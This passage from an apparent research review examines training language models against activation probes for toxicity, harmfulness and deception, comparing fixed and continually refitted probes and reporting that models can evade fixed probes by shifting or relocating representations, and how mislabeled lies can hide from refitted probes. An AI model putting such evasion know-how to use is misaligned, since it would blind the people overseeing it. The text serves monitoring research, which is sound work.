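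The lowest figure for refitted probes, 0.770, comes from the control that used no probe, so evasion can't have caused it. It may partly reflect a shortage of toxic examples for fitting a new probe. A model that is toxic 11% of the time produces about 55 toxic replies out of 500, compared with about 115 at the original rate. All the figures come from single runs, which Wehner and Fritz describe as noisy.

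The penalty experiment is the better test of the slack argument, because the probe did read the changing activations. Toxic replies fell by three in a hundred, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The single probe used in training ended with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 in the control, while refitted probes reached 0.973. Relocation would produce this pattern, but the effect is very small, and the old probe remained accurate.

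Most of the effect may have been a shift in scores. All the comments in the training text were toxic, so the model could reduce the penalty by lowering the probe's score on everything. Wehner and Fritz believe the scores fell while their order stayed much the same, and that a lower cutoff would recover most of the accuracy.

### Why ten probes add little

Ten probes gave better results than one in the preference experiment but not in the penalty experiment. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if researchers can refit the probe.

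The geometry helps explain this. The weights of their ten probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, so they might seem to monitor ten quite different directions. But suppose each probe consists of the same shared direction g plus an unrelated error from its small sample. A cosine of 0.25 between any two probes then means that each has a cosine of 0.5 with g, an angle of 60 degrees. Averaging the ten weight vectors cancels much of the error, and the cosine with g rises to

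0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/10) ≈ 0.88,

an angle of about 29 degrees. The ensemble is then simply a better estimate of one direction, which researchers could also get by fitting a single probe on more labels. If training penalises all ten probes separately, a model still has all but ten dimensions of the layer in the probe-invisible subspace. Refitting is more useful because the new probe can follow the concept to wherever it has moved.

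### Fixed probes and continually refitted ones

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes refitted throughout training. It used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with its refusals removed and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, both of which readily comply with harmful requests. The penalty applied to the activations of the model being trained, and a second loss term kept its answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

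With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. Linear probes refitted afterwards had an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the original probe's cutoff and were still easy to separate. This looks like relocation by the tests in the first table, but the old cutoff had failed without the models needing a new way to represent harmfulness.

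When the researchers updated the probe after each training step, the cutoff moved with the activations, so this kind of shift no longer helped evade the probe. Harmful answers became much less common, and refitted linear probes still had an AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama. The same procedure with a deception probe raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 on a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs.

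During training, the updated harmfulness probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their starting weights. The encoding may have moved less than that, since two probes at a wide angle to each other can give nearly the same scores. If it did move far, it remained linearly readable, as the argument from later layers predicts for a concept the model still uses.

Continually refitting the probe puts more pressure on a model to make a concept unreadable than a fixed probe does. A model can evade a fixed probe by moving the concept anywhere else, but refitting the probe finds it again. The model can then evade detection only by changing its behaviour or using an encoding that no probe of that kind can read. The experiment found little sign of such an encoding. In one version, the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every step, and some later layers became harder to read. The best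 layer's AUROC stayed within 0.04 of its original value, even when the training used a group of 16 nonlinear probes.

This is encouraging for monitoring, but the training was short, with 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. The change in behaviour was also not quite what developers would want, because the models almost never refused harmful requests outright and many of their answers were disrupted text. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", chicken fajitas.

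The results for honesty also depend on the test data. Refitted linear probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on examples similar to those used to fit them. On the benchmark that showed the improvement in honesty, their AUROC was only 0.73 before training against a single linear probe and 0.72 afterward. The training did not cause this weakness, but a monitor with that AUROC would miss many of the remaining lies.

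### Evasion and model size

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models trained against fixed probes learned to evade some of them. Evasion was similar in models from 7 to 14 billion parameters, and refitted probes detected slightly more than the fixed ones. Gupta and Jenner describe their work mainly as a stress test, so it shows that evasion is possible, not how often it would arise in normal training.

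The similar results do not settle whether larger models evade probes more easily. The study used only three models, from different families, with widths from 4,096 to 5,120. Over that range, typical interference between features falls by only about 11% if the number of active features stays the same, while the guaranteed number of nearly perpendicular directions rises about thirteenfold. If the number of directions determined how easily a model evades a probe, the widest model should have had a clear advantage. But differences in architecture and training between the families could hide such an effect or produce a false one.

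A better test would apply the same penalty to models from one family that differ only in width, with several training runs at each width. If slack matters, relocation should become more common as width grows, even after researchers correct for simple shifts in the scores. Continually refitting the probe would show whether loss of readability also becomes more common.

### Refitting needs trustworthy labels

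If a probe stops firing after developers train against it, there is reason to trust that probe less. There is reason to trust probing in general less if the behaviour continues and refitted probes also fail, provided that researchers have reliable labels from the contexts where the behaviour occurs and the same procedure worked before training. None of these experiments established that refitted probes fail under these conditions.

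The condition about labels is hard to meet, though cost is often not the main obstacle. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a reward probe with 3,766 labels that cost about $2.43. Knowing whether the labels are right is harder, particularly after training that may have taught the model to conceal what the labels describe.

Suppose a trained model gives 1,000 honest answers and 200 lies. Human graders recognise 100 of the lies, which the model represents along the direction a₁. They mistake the other 100, which it represents along a₂, for honest answers. A probe refitted to the graders' labels will point along a₁, and its AUROC on those labels will be close to 1. Its true AUROC will be about 0.75 if the missed lies get the same scores as honest answers. Testing the probe on the graders' labels cannot reveal the problem because they contain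 the same errors as the labels used to fit it.

Prasad and colleagues faced a milder form of this difficulty. They used the same language model, with largely the same instructions, to label the examples for their probes and to judge the final results, so any systematic mistake could have affected both. They checked some of its judgements by hand to reduce the risk.

Toxicity and harmfulness are relatively easy to label because a grader can judge them from the text. Whether a statement is a lie, however, depends on what the model represents as true, which may change during training. The experiment that continually refitted the probe ran the same labelled honest and deceptive answers through the current model at every step. A probe fitted this way may learn to detect text that reads like a lie, even if the current model would not be lying by writing it.

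Tasks with known answers avoid part of this problem. In Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles, a program determines what can be derived, so the truth labels stay correct however the model's answers change. Researchers would still need evidence that the model had worked out the right answer before calling a false one a lie. They would also need to keep some of these tasks out of training and choose them from the situations where they intend to use the probe.
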